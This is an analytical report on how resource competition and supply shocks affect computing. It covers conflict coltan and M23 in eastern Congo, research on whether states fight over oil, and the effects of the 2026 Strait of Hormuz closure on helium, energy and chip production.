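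China is adding electricity much faster than the United States. The IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) forecasts that demand will grow by 5.5 per cent in China in 2026 and by close to 2 per cent in the United States. China uses a little over 10,000 TWh a year, so its increase would be more than 550 TWh, which is more than all the world's data centres used in 2025. The American increase would be about 85 TWh. China also connected more than 400 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity in 2025, equal to about a third of all American generating capacity, although wind and solar plants run at full output only part of the time.

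Data centres in the United States used over 200 TWh in 2025, or 4.8 per cent of the country's electricity, up from 76 TWh in 2018. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that American electricity demand will keep rising by close to 2 per cent a year until 2030, more than twice the rate of the past decade. If the United States keeps its present share of the world's data centres, American data centres will account for nearly half of that growth. American utilities and regulators have little recent experience of expanding supply, because national consumption was almost flat for nearly two decades.

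Abundant power partly makes up for inefficient chips. If a Chinese chip needed twice as much electricity for the same calculation, costs would rise by 2.5 per cent in the example of the gigawatt site, the same as if the price of power doubled. But extra electricity cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks under American export controls. Building power plants faster would help China most if its chip supply improved. For American companies, which can buy the best chips, the wait for a power connection is already expensive.

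## Whether competition for coltan and oil causes wars

Queues for turbines and power lines delay data centres in peacetime. A war can stop a supply altogether, and many people believe that competition for resources causes such wars.

The belief that competition for resources causes wars combines three claims, which need different evidence. The first is that scarcity makes states fight, so a country short of oil or metal attacks one that has it. The second is that valuable deposits finance armed groups, which can happen even when the material is plentiful. The third is that wars begun for other reasons interrupt supply, as the 2026 war with Iran did when it closed the Strait of Hormuz. If the first claim is right, growing demand for computing could cause wars between the countries competing to build it, but if deposits mainly finance local armed groups, the same demand could worsen wars far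 from any data centre and barely change the number of chips.

### The coltan price spike of 2000

In 2000 Sony announced its PlayStation 2 games console, which contains tantalum, and processing companies rushed to buy coltan, a tantalum ore. The price of coltan rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram during the year and collapsed around Christmas. The end of speculative buying, which Sánchez de la Sierra (2018) describes in *On the Origins of the State*, explains the collapse better than his claim that the console failed. The PlayStation 2 became the best-selling console in history. Events in Congo did not cause the price spike, so he could treat it almost as an experiment.

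The price spike did not start the Second Congo War, which had begun in 1998. Rebels and militias already controlled the eastern half of the country. Sánchez de la Sierra studied what these groups did when the ore near some villages suddenly became worth several times as much.

Sánchez de la Sierra sent ten surveyors to reconstruct the history of 239 villages and their 411 mines, year by year from 1995, because the government kept no usable records there. In each village, residents who knew its past spent a week compiling an account. The surveyors interviewed six to eight households in private and then compared the two versions at a day-long meeting. He then compared how armed groups' behaviour changed in coltan areas and in other areas as world prices moved.

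He used gold as a comparison because it is much easier to hide. The gold price rose steeply after 2006.

| | Coltan | Gold |
|---|---|---|
| One miner's daily output | About 20 kilograms | 1 to 10 grams |
| Whether miners can hide it | No | Yes, sometimes by swallowing it |
| Where armed groups settled when the price rose | At the mines | In the villages where miners' families live |
| Main way of raising money | A tax on each load leaving the mine | Fees for permission to work, and taxes in the villages |

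In 2000 the share of coltan districts that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points, compared with 25 points in gold districts. But a group that captured a coltan mine often stayed to tax the ore and keep rivals away. Economists call such a group a "stationary bandit". Doubling the coltan price raised an index of taxation, control and protection at coltan mines by 0.16 standard deviations. The effect was concentrated near airstrips, because traders flew the ore out. Doubling the gold price raised a similar index in the villages by 0.33 standard deviations.

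Villagers were sometimes better off under a single armed group. Sánchez de la Sierra measured household welfare by cattle purchases, weddings and the number of people moving in. Welfare was 0.24 standard deviations higher under militias and 0.32 higher under units of the Congolese army, which ran similar protection rackets. There was no such gain under groups with foreign ties, which carried out 60 per cent of the 931 village attacks in the survey. He counts M23, the rebel group that now controls Congo's most important coltan mines, among these groups.

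The study's main weakness is that it relies on memories up to two decades old. Congo also produced about 12 per cent of the world's coltan in 2000, so fighting there could have affected the price slightly. However, the coltan results stayed the same when Sánchez de la Sierra used only data from 1999 to 2001, a period in which speculation was driving the price.

### When higher prices bring more violence

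Berman, Couttenier and colleagues tested the link between minerals and violence in *This Mine is Mine! How minerals fuel conflicts in Africa*. They divided Africa into squares about 55 kilometres across and recorded whether each square had a working mine and any violence in each year from 1997 to 2010. They then checked whether violence in a mining square became more likely when the world price of its main mineral rose. Because this compares each square with itself in other years, lasting differences between places, such as remoteness, cannot explain the result.

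Berman and colleagues found that a price rise of one standard deviation increased the yearly chance of violence in a map square with a mine from 16.5 to 20.3 per cent. In an early version of their paper, they attributed 13 to 21 per cent of average violence in African countries to the rise in mineral prices over the period. In the version published in 2017, they attributed up to a quarter of it to that rise.

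They also found that a group that captured a mining area became more likely to fight elsewhere in the country in later years, probably because income from the mine paid for the fighting. Their data cover mostly large industrial mines, so they are only indirect evidence about places where people dig by hand, such as eastern Congo.

Higher prices can also reduce violence, as Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas showed for Colombia in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2013). Coffee growing employs many people, so when the coffee price fell by about two thirds between 1997 and 2003, rural wages fell too, and joining an armed group became a more attractive way to earn a living. In the average coffee-growing municipality, guerrilla attacks rose by 18 per cent and paramilitary attacks by 31 per cent, relative to places that grew no coffee.

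Oil had the opposite effect. It employs few people but brings local governments large sums that armed groups can extort. As the oil price rose between 1998 and 2005, paramilitary attacks increased by an extra 14 per cent in the average oil-producing municipality.

Coltan mining employs many people, as coffee growing does, and armed groups can easily tax coltan, as they can oil. A higher price could draw people away from fighting or give armed groups more to fight over. The attacks of 2000 suggest that the second effect was stronger in eastern Congo.

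These studies explain where fighters go and how they pay for a war better than they explain why wars start. Berman and colleagues describe country-level research as contradictory. One study found that oil discoveries increase conflict, while another found no effect after accounting for lasting differences between countries. A third found that changes in commodity prices were unrelated to the outbreak of conflicts.

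### M23 and the mines at Rubaya

The March 23 Movement (M23) is named after the date of a 2009 peace agreement that its founders accused the Congolese government of breaking. Congolese Tutsis have led much of the movement. It resumed its rebellion in 2021 with help from Rwanda. Rwanda says it faces a threat from the FDLR, a Hutu militia in eastern Congo whose founders included perpetrators of the 1994 genocide.

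The campaign group Global Witness investigated the coltan trade for a year and reports in *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026) that M23 at first showed little interest in minerals. In late 2023 M23 seized the main roads around Rubaya, a town in North Kivu province whose mines supply about 15 per cent of the world's tantalum. By April 2024 it also controlled the mines. In early 2025 it captured Goma and Bukavu, the two largest cities in the region.

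M23 charges traders $4 for each kilogram of coltan, and the traders pay the Rwandan government another $3. United Nations experts estimate that M23 has earned about $800,000 a month from coltan since May 2024, or nearly $10 million a year. At 2025 ore prices, the world's tantalum output was worth about $550 million, and 15 per cent of it was worth about $80 million. The total is less than a thousandth of what companies spend on data centres in a year. Technology companies can easily buy the tantalum they need, so they gain nothing from a war over it, but revenue from a single group of mines can fund a good part of a rebellion.

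Behalal (2026) argues in *Violence for Sale*, a report for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, that access to minerals and trade routes appears to drive M23's advances. UN experts similarly said that Rwanda backed the rebels to "control the territory of the DRC and its natural resources" (iNFOnews, *UN experts say Rwanda supported rebels in Congo and smuggled minerals*). The order of events suggests a more mixed explanation, because M23 had been fighting for more than two years before it took the mines. The mines then gave it a strong reason to keep the territory.

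The Congolese side also profits from the war. According to Behalal, the government has handed much of its security to local militias, the Ugandan army and private military companies. The militias collect illegal taxes, Congolese soldiers have sought a share of the illicit timber trade, and some Ugandan soldiers allegedly traffic gold. Many of the people who would have to stop fighting therefore earn money from the war.

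Miners have gained little from M23's control. allAfrica's *M23 Fighters Abused Miners and Trafficked Gold and Coltan to Rwanda* (2026) reports on an Amnesty International investigation based on 26 interviews and on photographs and videos from the mines. Amnesty documented the killing of 18 miners at Rubaya and at Lomera, a gold mine in South Kivu. Miners also described beatings and forced labour that often kept them underground for more than a week at a time. Neither M23 nor the Rwandan government replied to Amnesty's request for comment.

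### Rwanda's response

Rwanda denied for years that it backed M23. When UN experts reported in July 2025 that at least 6,000 Rwandan soldiers had been in Congo at the start of that year, a Rwandan government spokesperson said the experts had misrepresented the country's security concerns, according to Engineering News' *Mineral smuggling from Congo to Rwanda at ‘unprecedented levels’, UN says*. Umunota's *Rwanda rejects UN report linking it to M23 rebel group* reports that the foreign minister said the experts' next report, in December 2025, was biased.

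Rwanda's denials weakened in early 2026. The Human Rights Foundation (2026), an advocacy group, reports that Rwanda's ambassador to the United States acknowledged "security coordination" with M23. President Paul Kagame said that Rwanda's only interest in Congo was security. Rwanda still denied any part in smuggling, according to bne IntelliNews' *Conflict coltan from DRC entering global supply chains via Rwanda* (2026).

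*Global Witness in service of a new scramble for Congolese minerals*, an opinion article in the Rwandan newspaper The New Times, complains that Global Witness produced no shipping manifests or customs declarations. The complaint has some force against the accusations about particular companies, which rest largely on interviews with traders. It is much weaker against the general claim of smuggling, because the UN experts reached the same conclusion and the trade figures support it. Rwanda could settle much of the argument by using a German test that identifies an ore's origin from its chemical composition, but it has refused, questioning the test's reliability.

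### Whether the war cut supply or rerouted it

Nearly all the evidence suggests that the war rerouted the coltan. UN experts estimate that traders smuggled more than 120 tonnes of coltan a month from Rubaya to Rwanda between May and October 2024. If that ore contained about 30 per cent tantalum oxide, it would yield roughly 350 tonnes of tantalum a year at that rate, or 14 per cent of world mine output in 2025. That is almost exactly the share Rubaya is thought to supply, so most of its output was probably still reaching buyers.

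Rwanda officially exported more than 2.5 times as much coltan in 2025 as in 2021. Global Witness traces the trade from motorbikes and cars on the road to Goma, through exporters in Rwanda's capital, Kigali, to smelters in China and Kazakhstan. Seven companies handled almost 85 per cent of Rwanda's exports, and traders said that at least five of them bought smuggled ore. Global Witness thinks the metal may have reached products made by Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, among others. Smelters mix ore from many mines, so nobody can tell whether a particular server contains metal from smuggled ore.

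ITSCI, the main scheme for tracing these minerals, disputes the UN estimate. It says that tantalum ore carrying its tags in Rwanda rose by only 300 tonnes in 2024, whereas eight months of smuggling at 120 tonnes a month would come to 960. Global Witness replies that a lot of ore was already crossing the border before M23 took the mines. Other countries also reported importing more coltan from Rwanda than Rwanda said it exported, so some ore may have left without tags. The disagreement concerns how much of the trade is new, and neither side suggests that Rubaya's ore stopped reaching the market.

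Accidents may have disrupted supply more than the fighting did. At least four deadly landslides have hit the Rubaya mines since M23 took over, and a landslide at a Congolese mine contributed to the rise in tantalum prices in early 2026.

Two Global Witness staff members warn in *Conflict Coltan, AI Demand and the Risk of Runaway Harm* (allAfrica, 2026) that AI could make control of the mines more lucrative. The results from the 2000 price spike support this, but the effect would probably be modest. By Sánchez de la Sierra's estimate, a 43 per cent rise in price, like the one in early 2026, would raise his index of armed control by only about 0.08 standard deviations. AI servers probably use less than 2 per cent of the world's tantalum. M23 also charges a fixed sum per kilogram, so it would earn more from a higher price only if it raised the charge or sold more ore.

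### The agreement between the United States and Congo

The United States and Congo signed a strategic partnership in Washington on 4 December 2025. Congo agreed to list mining assets on which American investors can make the first offer. In return, it got American diplomatic support on security in eastern Congo, according to New Vision's *US targets Africa's critical minerals to counter rivals* (2026).

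Nearly a year later, the clearest result was a trial shipment of 12,000 tonnes of copper to Project Vault, the American reserve of critical minerals. allAfrica's *Un an après l'accord stratégique avec les États-Unis* (2026), a report by Radio France Internationale, adds that Congo's state mining company plans to buy 100,000 tonnes from the Tenke Fungurume mine for the American market. At 27 tonnes of copper per megawatt, the shipment would supply about 440 megawatts of data centres, and the planned purchase about 3,700 megawatts. The two governments have not said how much American companies have invested or how many jobs the partnership has created.

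The copper comes from southern Congo, far from M23's territory. Congo has also reportedly discussed Rubaya as an asset for American-linked investors, although the government does not control the mines there. An investor could do little with a claim to Rubaya unless M23 withdrew, so the offer gives Washington a commercial reason to press Rwanda for a withdrawal. The offer could also draw the United States further into the conflict.

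The fighting continues despite several rounds of mediation, and New Vision quotes a Congolese analyst who expects investors to stay cautious until security improves. Democrats, who won control of Congress in November 2026, plan to investigate how the Trump administration negotiated its mineral deals.

Congo's government can also withhold minerals. Congo is the world's largest producer of cobalt, and its government has suspended exports from December 2026 to support the price. It can halt official cobalt shipments by decree, whereas armed groups need to sell their coltan because they live off the proceeds.

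### Rules against conflict minerals

In 2010 the United States tried to cut armed groups off from this money through Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about financial regulation. The section requires companies listed in the United States to disclose whether any tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products may have come from Congo or its neighbours and may have financed armed groups.

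Many buyers left the region in 2011, although the law did not ban purchases and regulators had not yet written the detailed rules. Congo's government had already suspended mining in the eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011. Miners who dug by hand lost much of their income.

Several studies found that violence increased after the law. In *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (2017), Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim concluded that armed groups looted civilians more often and that battles shifted towards gold mines, which the rules hardly affected because gold is so easy to smuggle. In *More legislation, more violence?* (2018), Nik Stoop, Marijke Verpoorten and Peter van der Windt extended the analysis to 2015. In territories with an average number of gold mines, they found 44 per cent more battles, 51 per cent more looting and 28 per cent more violence against civilians than before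 the law.

Parker, Jeremy Foltz and David Elsea estimated in *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights* (2016) that the sanctions raised the probability of infant death in villages near the affected mines by at least 143 per cent. They also found some evidence that mothers were getting less health care.

*On the Ends of the State*, by Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues, suggests why looting rose. It examines a military operation that permanently stopped armed groups from taxing certain Congolese villages. The same groups then turned to robbing those villages violently. A boycott can have a similar effect if it makes a mine worthless to an armed group but leaves the group armed.

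The Enough Project, an American campaign group, and other defenders of the law blame much of the early harm on Congo's mining ban and on companies that boycotted the region instead of checking their suppliers. The ban began only two months after the law passed, so researchers cannot fully separate their effects. Defenders also cite surveys from the mid-2010s in which about four fifths of tin, tantalum and tungsten miners worked at sites free of armed groups. Lapique, summarising the work of Berman's team, writes that anti-corruption and transparency measures have had good effects in practice.

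The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2024 that it had found no evidence that the law's disclosure rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo. Regulators had already weakened the rule in 2017, when staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission said they would not recommend action against companies that skipped the most demanding checks.

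Tracing schemes have not kept Rubaya's coltan out of the market either. One scheme, ITSCI, puts numbered tags on bags of supposedly conflict-free ore. Smugglers told Global Witness that they could get tags in Rwanda for ore from Rubaya, and one said the mining authorities brought as many as he needed. ITSCI says its system works, pointing to its incident reports and the exporters it has suspended. In response to the investigation, ITSCI (2026) agreed that buyers should withdraw when they cannot reduce the risk of financing an armed group.

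Global Witness and Amnesty want companies to stop buying Rwandan coltan until the smuggling ends, although Global Witness would exempt buyers who do their own checks on where the ore comes from. A boycott would put more pressure on Rwanda than the 2010 law did, because coltan is its second-largest export, after gold. But it would also hurt honest Rwandan miners, and M23 could rely more on gold or take more from civilians. The evidence from 2011 suggests that a boycott could do serious harm if there is no plan for the miners or for the armed men who tax them.

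### Whether states fight for oil

The American security scholar Michael Klare made the best-known argument that states will fight over resources in *Resource Wars* (2001). He argued that competition for oil, water and minerals would replace the ideological rivalry of the Cold War as a leading cause of conflict, because demand was growing, supplies were limited, and many of the richest deposits lay in disputed areas such as the Persian Gulf, the Caspian basin and the South China Sea. Great powers do spend heavily on protecting oil supplies, and in 1980 President Jimmy Carter declared that the United States would use force if necessary to stop an outside power from controlling the Gulf.

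Protecting a trade route, however, is different from invading a country to take its oil. In *The Oil Wars Myth* (2020), the political scientist Emily Meierding examined about a century of conflicts and found that states had fought minor clashes over oil but had not started major wars mainly to seize it.

Meierding argues that states are reluctant to fight over oilfields because it is hard to profit from conquering them. An invasion can damage the wells, and the local population may sabotage the pipelines. Other countries may impose sanctions or send troops, and foreign oil companies may refuse to invest in occupied territory. Buying oil is usually much cheaper. These obstacles are smaller at Rubaya, where miners use hand tools, M23 can force them to keep working, and traders can carry the ore away on motorbikes. This helps explain why armed groups fight over coltan mines more readily than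 states fight over oilfields.

In *The Geography of Interstate Resource Wars* (2015), Francesco Caselli, Massimo Morelli and Dominic Rohner found, less reassuringly, that conflict between neighbouring countries since the Second World War was more likely when one had oil, especially if the oilfields lay near the border. This contradicts Meierding's finding less than it seems to, because their study includes armed disputes short of war, and Meierding accepts that states have clashed over oil on a small scale.

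Oil can also make the countries that own it more aggressive. Jeff Colgan, another political scientist, defines a petrostate in *Petro-Aggression* (2013) as a country whose net oil exports are worth at least a tenth of its economy. By his count, petrostates have got into armed disputes with other countries about 50% more often than other states have. The danger is greatest under revolutionary leaders, who tend to take more risks and can use oil money to buy weapons and reward supporters. Most petrostates have no such leader, and many have good reason to avoid war to protect their exports. In *Fueling the Fire* (2013), Colgan linked between a quarter and a half of the wars between states since 1973 to oil through eight mechanisms, only one of which was fighting to own oil.

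### Japan in 1941

Japan's attack on the United States is probably the strongest case for the view that scarcity makes states fight. Japan bought about four fifths of its oil from the United States. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, the American government froze Japan's assets, and oil sales stopped within weeks. Britain and the Netherlands also cut off trade. Japan's stored oil would have lasted less than two years of war. In December it attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet from interfering while Japanese forces seized South-East Asia, including the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

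But Japan had occupied Manchuria in 1931 and had been fighting a full-scale war in China since 1937. The embargo was a response to that expansion. Japanese leaders could probably have restored their oil imports by agreeing to withdraw, but they were unwilling to give up what they had conquered. Meierding therefore treats the attack on the Dutch East Indies as an oil campaign within an existing war.

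Oil does not explain why Japan set out to build an empire, but it does explain much of why Japan attacked the United States when it did. Without the American oil embargo, the Pacific war might have started later or taken a different course. Japan was short of oil because the embargo cut off its supply, not because the world was running out. Capturing oil fields in Southeast Asia relieved the shortage only briefly. American submarines sank so many tankers that shipments from those fields peaked in 1943 and had almost stopped by early 1945.

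### Iraq in 1990

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it had about a tenth of the world's oil reserves but was short of money. It had borrowed tens of billions of dollars to fight Iran between 1980 and 1988, and the price of oil had fallen by about a quarter in the first half of 1990. Saddam Hussein accused Kuwait of pushing the price down by producing more than it had agreed to, and of taking oil from a field that crosses the border.

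Klare's supporters can fairly point out that Kuwait's oil was a large part of what Iraq stood to gain, since with it Iraq would have controlled about a fifth of the world's reserves. Meierding accepts that this case comes closest to a war for oil, but argues that Hussein also believed the United States and its Gulf allies were trying to bring down his government. In her view, he took Kuwait's oil in a desperate attempt to survive. Colgan's theory fits as well, since Hussein was a revolutionary leader with a large oil income who had already invaded Iran. Whichever explanation is best, Iraq invaded when oil was cheap and plentiful, the opposite of what a theory based on scarcity would predict.

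Four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the United Nations banned oil exports from both countries, so Iraq could not sell the oil it had seized. The ban removed more than 4 million barrels a day from the market and roughly doubled the price within two months. Saudi Arabia and other producers then filled most of the gap by pumping more. By the end of February 1991, an American-led coalition had driven the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, and the retreating troops had set fire to more than 600 oil wells.

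## What the 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz did to computing

The war with Iran that began in February 2026 took about three times as much Gulf oil off the market as the embargo on Iraq and Kuwait did in 1990. It also cut off about a third of the world's helium supply, which chip plants use in hundreds of steps, and a third of Taiwan's liquefied gas. If a large resource shock slows computing, the effect should have appeared in 2026.

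### From the first strikes to December

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, and Iran closed the strait to normal tanker traffic. *Lessons on Energy Security after the Hormuz Crisis*, from the Energy Transitions Commission, puts the affected oil at 18.4 million barrels a day, about a fifth of world supply. Immediate offsets reduced the shortfall to around 11 million barrels a day.

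On 2 March Iran attacked Ras Laffan, an industrial city in northern Qatar. The city has the world's biggest export plant for liquefied natural gas (LNG), gas chilled to a liquid so that ships can carry it. Qatar stopped production. Missiles hit the site again on 18 March and put 17 per cent of the country's LNG capacity out of action, perhaps for as long as five years, according to *Helium under pressure*, an article from the Qatar Financial Centre.

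A ceasefire in early April let Qatar send engineers back to the plant (Stapczynski and El Wardany, 2026). Later that month Fatih Birol, the head of the IEA, called the episode "the largest energy crisis in history". He said the world was losing about 13 million barrels of oil a day, compared with 5 million in each of the oil crises of the 1970s (Fortune, 2026). The difference is smaller as a share of world consumption, which was less than 60 million barrels a day in 1973 and is over 100 million now.

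In June the United States and Iran agreed to end the war, reopen the strait and lift an American naval blockade, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IEA Sees Gradual Hormuz Recovery Tipping Into Significant 2027 Surplus*. The recovery soon stalled. An explosion during the restart of Ras Laffan on 21 June injured 54 people and left 18 missing, GAPP Oil's *QatarEnergy confirms explosion during Ras Laffan restart* reported. Fighting resumed on 7 and 8 July. Iran's Revolutionary Guards vowed that not a "single drop" of oil or gas would pass, and oil rose above $90 a barrel, according to Al-Monitor's *Oil tops $90 as Iran warns Hormuz 'will not be safe'* (2026). By August the renewed fighting was draining oil stocks, gCaptain's *IEA Warns Oil Market Risks Mount as Hormuz Disruptions Drain Inventories* (2026) reported.

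Oil then recovered much faster than gas. American forces began to protect a shipping lane near the coast of Oman, and tankers now shuttle through it at night with their tracking systems off. By November, 26 seafarers had died. Crude exports from the Gulf averaged about 13 million barrels a day that month, some 80 per cent of the pre-war level, and a third of those exports bypassed the strait by pipeline, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Oil is still flowing from the Mideast* (2026).

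Qatar extended its suspension of LNG deliveries to major Asian and European buyers into November and early December (The National, *Qatar extends LNG force majeure as Hormuz disruption threatens winter supply*, 2026). On 5 December, its energy minister said the damaged LNG units would restart by mid-2029, ahead of schedule (Cabral, *QatarEnergy's damaged facilities to be back online ahead of schedule*, 2026).

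| | Normal supply | Worst loss | Position in autumn | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 20 million barrels a day through the strait | 14 million barrels a day of Gulf output shut in | 11.8 million barrels a day through the strait in October | Over $100 a barrel in spring, $96 on 2 December |
| LNG | 110 billion cubic metres a year | April exports 95% lower than a year earlier | At least 20 cargoes from early September to 20 October | Over $25 per million British thermal units in Asia in spring |
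| Helium | About a third of world supply | All Qatari output | Partial restart | $600–1,200 per thousand cubic feet in October, about triple the pre-war price |

The October oil flow comes from Waters's *IEA suggests oil market is straightening out*, and the number of LNG cargoes comes from Sergie's *Qatar is ramping up liquefied natural gas exports as prices surge* (2026). Qatar sent out roughly 20 LNG cargoes a week before the war. Down To Earth gives the spring prices, and Ship & Bunker's *Oil Gains As Iran Sabre-Rattling Intensifies But Hormuz Flows Remain Intact* (2026) gives the December price. The helium prices come from *美伊冲突以来，氦气价格已翻三倍* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

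By 19 November the global market had lost 2.8 billion barrels of oil and 60 billion cubic metres of gas, according to IEA figures reported by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *Global Market Lost 2.8Bln Barrels of Oil Due to Middle East Crisis* (2026). That is nearly four weeks of the world's oil supply and about 1.5 per cent of its annual gas use.

### Four routes from the Gulf to a chip plant

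The closure affected computing most directly through helium. Qatar separates it from natural gas at Ras Laffan, so helium production stopped when the gas plants did. Surya Iyer, president of the American chipmaker Polar Semiconductor, told 凤凰网 that 40 to 50 per cent of the machines in a chip plant use helium and that all production would stop without it. Other unreactive gases can carry heat away as helium does, but neon might cost 10,000 times as much, the physicist Moses Chan said in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026).

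The countries that make most of the world's advanced chips were unusually exposed. Taiwan bought nearly 88 per cent of its imported rare gases, a group that includes helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 per cent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). QFC says China and South Korea each got more than half their helium from Qatar.

The closure also affected computing through the power grid. Taiwan imports more than 95 per cent of its energy, closed its last nuclear reactor in 2025 and generates over 40 per cent of its electricity from gas. Since about a third of its LNG came from Qatar, Qatari gas supplied roughly a seventh of the island's electricity. Taiwan can store only about 11 days' worth of LNG. South Korea was less vulnerable because it gets more than half of its power from nuclear reactors and coal.

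Chemicals were a third route by which the closure could affect computing. Chipmakers clean wafers with very pure sulphuric acid and use ammonia to deposit some insulating layers. Both are made from products that the Gulf exports in bulk. Global Issues' *Strait of Hormuz disruption hits energy, fertilizer and industrial trade* (2026) reports figures from the International Trade Centre, a joint agency of the United Nations and the World Trade Organization. The region's ammonia exports were 75 per cent lower in April 2026 than in April 2025, and its methanol exports were 80 per cent lower. Exporters elsewhere fully replaced the missing ammonia but not the methanol. Chip plants need small amounts of these chemicals compared with farms and other factories, so a sulphur shortage was more likely to affect computing through the copper mines that leach ore with sulphuric acid.

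The disruption to shipping itself affected computing mainly through the supply of helium. Helium travels as a liquid in insulated containers and starts to boil off after about six weeks, so a container stuck in the Gulf loses its contents. A market specialist quoted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that republishes news, said there was little scope to send helium overland through Saudi Arabia instead. Finished chips mostly leave Taiwan and South Korea by air, so the closure did not stop them.

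### Predictions in March and April

Chan (2026), in *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar*, wrote on 21 March that helium shortages would start to have effects within a few weeks and threatened the supply chains behind the AI boom. A few days earlier, the helium consultant Phil Kornbluth had estimated in The National (2026) that other sources would replace only around half of the Qatari supply. He expected 600 to 700 million cubic feet from Amur, a new Russian plant, about 300 million from a storage site in Germany, and some more from American caverns. He expected a significant shortage as soon as buyers had used up their stocks.

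QFC thought the industry could cope for longer, but that chipmakers could face "meaningful constraints" if the disruption lasted through the end of the summer, with Taiwan, South Korea and China worst affected.

Others expected little disruption. Dan Hutcheson, an analyst at the research company TechInsights, predicted on 27 March that the industry's supply managers would solve the problem with hardly any effect on sales. On 16 April TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said the company had a safety stock and several suppliers in different regions. The bank UBS predicted "limited disruption" at TSMC from tight helium supplies and thought AI spending would hold up unless the conflict dragged on, according to ARY News' *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in 'near term'* (2026).

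### What happened to the chipmakers

TSMC made a record net profit of NT$572.5 billion ($18 billion) from January to March, 58 per cent more than a year earlier, and its revenue rose by 35 per cent. Those results are weak evidence of the closure's effect, because the war was under way for only the last month of the quarter and plants still had helium from before the war.

After ten weeks of war, Hutcheson found no measurable effect on the chip industry's sales or production (*The Iran War's Helium disconnect update*, 2026). Samsung and SK Hynix had reported limited helium stocks, but neither seemed to be running short. In June TSMC said it expected no significant impact, and the European chipmakers Infineon and STMicroelectronics reported normal production (Petroni and Orru, *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*).

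By November the strait had remained closed past QFC's deadline. Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company shutting a plant. She does not run a chip plant, so this is weaker evidence than production figures, but a large chipmaker would have had difficulty hiding a shutdown.

Sales of AI chips also kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, based on data through mid-2026, which include the first four months of the war. But this estimate is an average over more than two years, so one slightly weaker quarter would barely change it.

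A few companies did report costs. GlobalFoundries, an American maker of less advanced chips, expected the helium shortage to reduce its profit margin by about half a percentage point in each remaining quarter of 2026. On quarterly sales of roughly $1.7 billion, that is about $8 million. Polar Semiconductor faced higher prices, and one of its three helium suppliers also limited how much each customer could buy.

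Hard-drive makers, which fill large drives with helium to reduce drag on the spinning disks, could pass on the cost. MEXC reports that Seagate and Western Digital had already allocated their 2026 output and raised their prices. Demand from AI data centres was the main reason for both, so the war does not explain the whole price increase.

### Why the helium didn't run out

Kornbluth's figures imply that Qatar supplied about 2 billion cubic feet of helium a year, out of a world total of about 6 billion. Chip companies use about a quarter of the total, or 1.5 billion, according to Andrei Quinn-Barabanov, who follows supply chains for the rating agency Moody's. He told Petroni and Orru that existing storage caverns hold more than chip companies use in a year.

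These caverns are hollows in underground salt, which is tight enough to hold helium, a gas that leaks through most materials. Only three large sites exist, in Texas, Germany and Russia. The gas company Linde opened a cavern in Beaumont, Texas, in 2025 with room for more than 3 billion cubic feet. Air Products, a rival, used its own cavern there to supply customers after supplies from Qatar stopped. The American government played little part, having sold its federal helium reserve in 2024. The Department of Energy did not decide to put helium back on its list of critical materials until October 2026.

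Recycling reduced the amount of helium that chipmakers had to buy. Hutcheson reports that TSMC recovers 80 to 90 per cent of the helium it uses. Raising recovery from 80 to 90 per cent halves the amount a plant has to buy, from 20 cubic feet for every 100 it uses to 10. Samsung has its own recycling system and is investing to install it faster.

American producers also exported more helium, with shipments up 70 per cent since the war began, according to 凤凰网. By July the United States had become the largest source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). This replaced one concentrated source with another. Most American helium comes from a single plant in Wyoming, according to 凤凰网, and Marketplace puts the state's share of world supply at 20 per cent. A fire at the plant during the closure would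 have removed more than half as much helium from the market as had already been lost in Qatar.

Long-term contracts determined who got the gas, because a supplier that runs short usually serves its contract customers first. Most large chipmakers buy under such contracts, and they arranged more during the war. Samsung signed with Air Products in April for a plant in South Korea, and Air Liquide agreed to supply SK Hynix with high-purity gases.

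Quinn-Barabanov thinks the main reason was that chipmakers' margins let them "outbid nearly all other users". Helium, like gallium, is a very small share of chipmakers' costs. Even if chip companies had bought all 1.5 billion cubic feet at $1,200 per thousand, the top of the October range, they would have paid $1.8 billion a year, or about 0.2 per cent of the chip industry's 2025 sales.

### Who went short

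If chipmakers kept all their helium, other users, who had bought three quarters of the world's supply, had to absorb the whole shortage. If a third of world supply disappeared and other sources replaced half of that, the shortage would be a sixth of world supply, and these users would have to cut their use by about 22 per cent or draw on stocks. They include hospitals, which cool MRI scanners with liquid helium, as well as rocket builders, optical-fibre makers and sellers of party balloons. Balloon sellers can mix in another gas, but hospitals have to re-engineer their scanners before they can recycle the helium.

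The oil shortage was similarly uneven. Japan had bought 91 per cent of its crude from the Gulf countries, and its total crude imports in April were 64 per cent lower than a year earlier. Thailand's crude imports rose by 62 per cent because its refiners found other sellers. Farmers were also badly exposed, since about a third of the world's traded urea, a nitrogen fertiliser, passes through the strait. The Gulf's urea exports in April were down 83 per cent.

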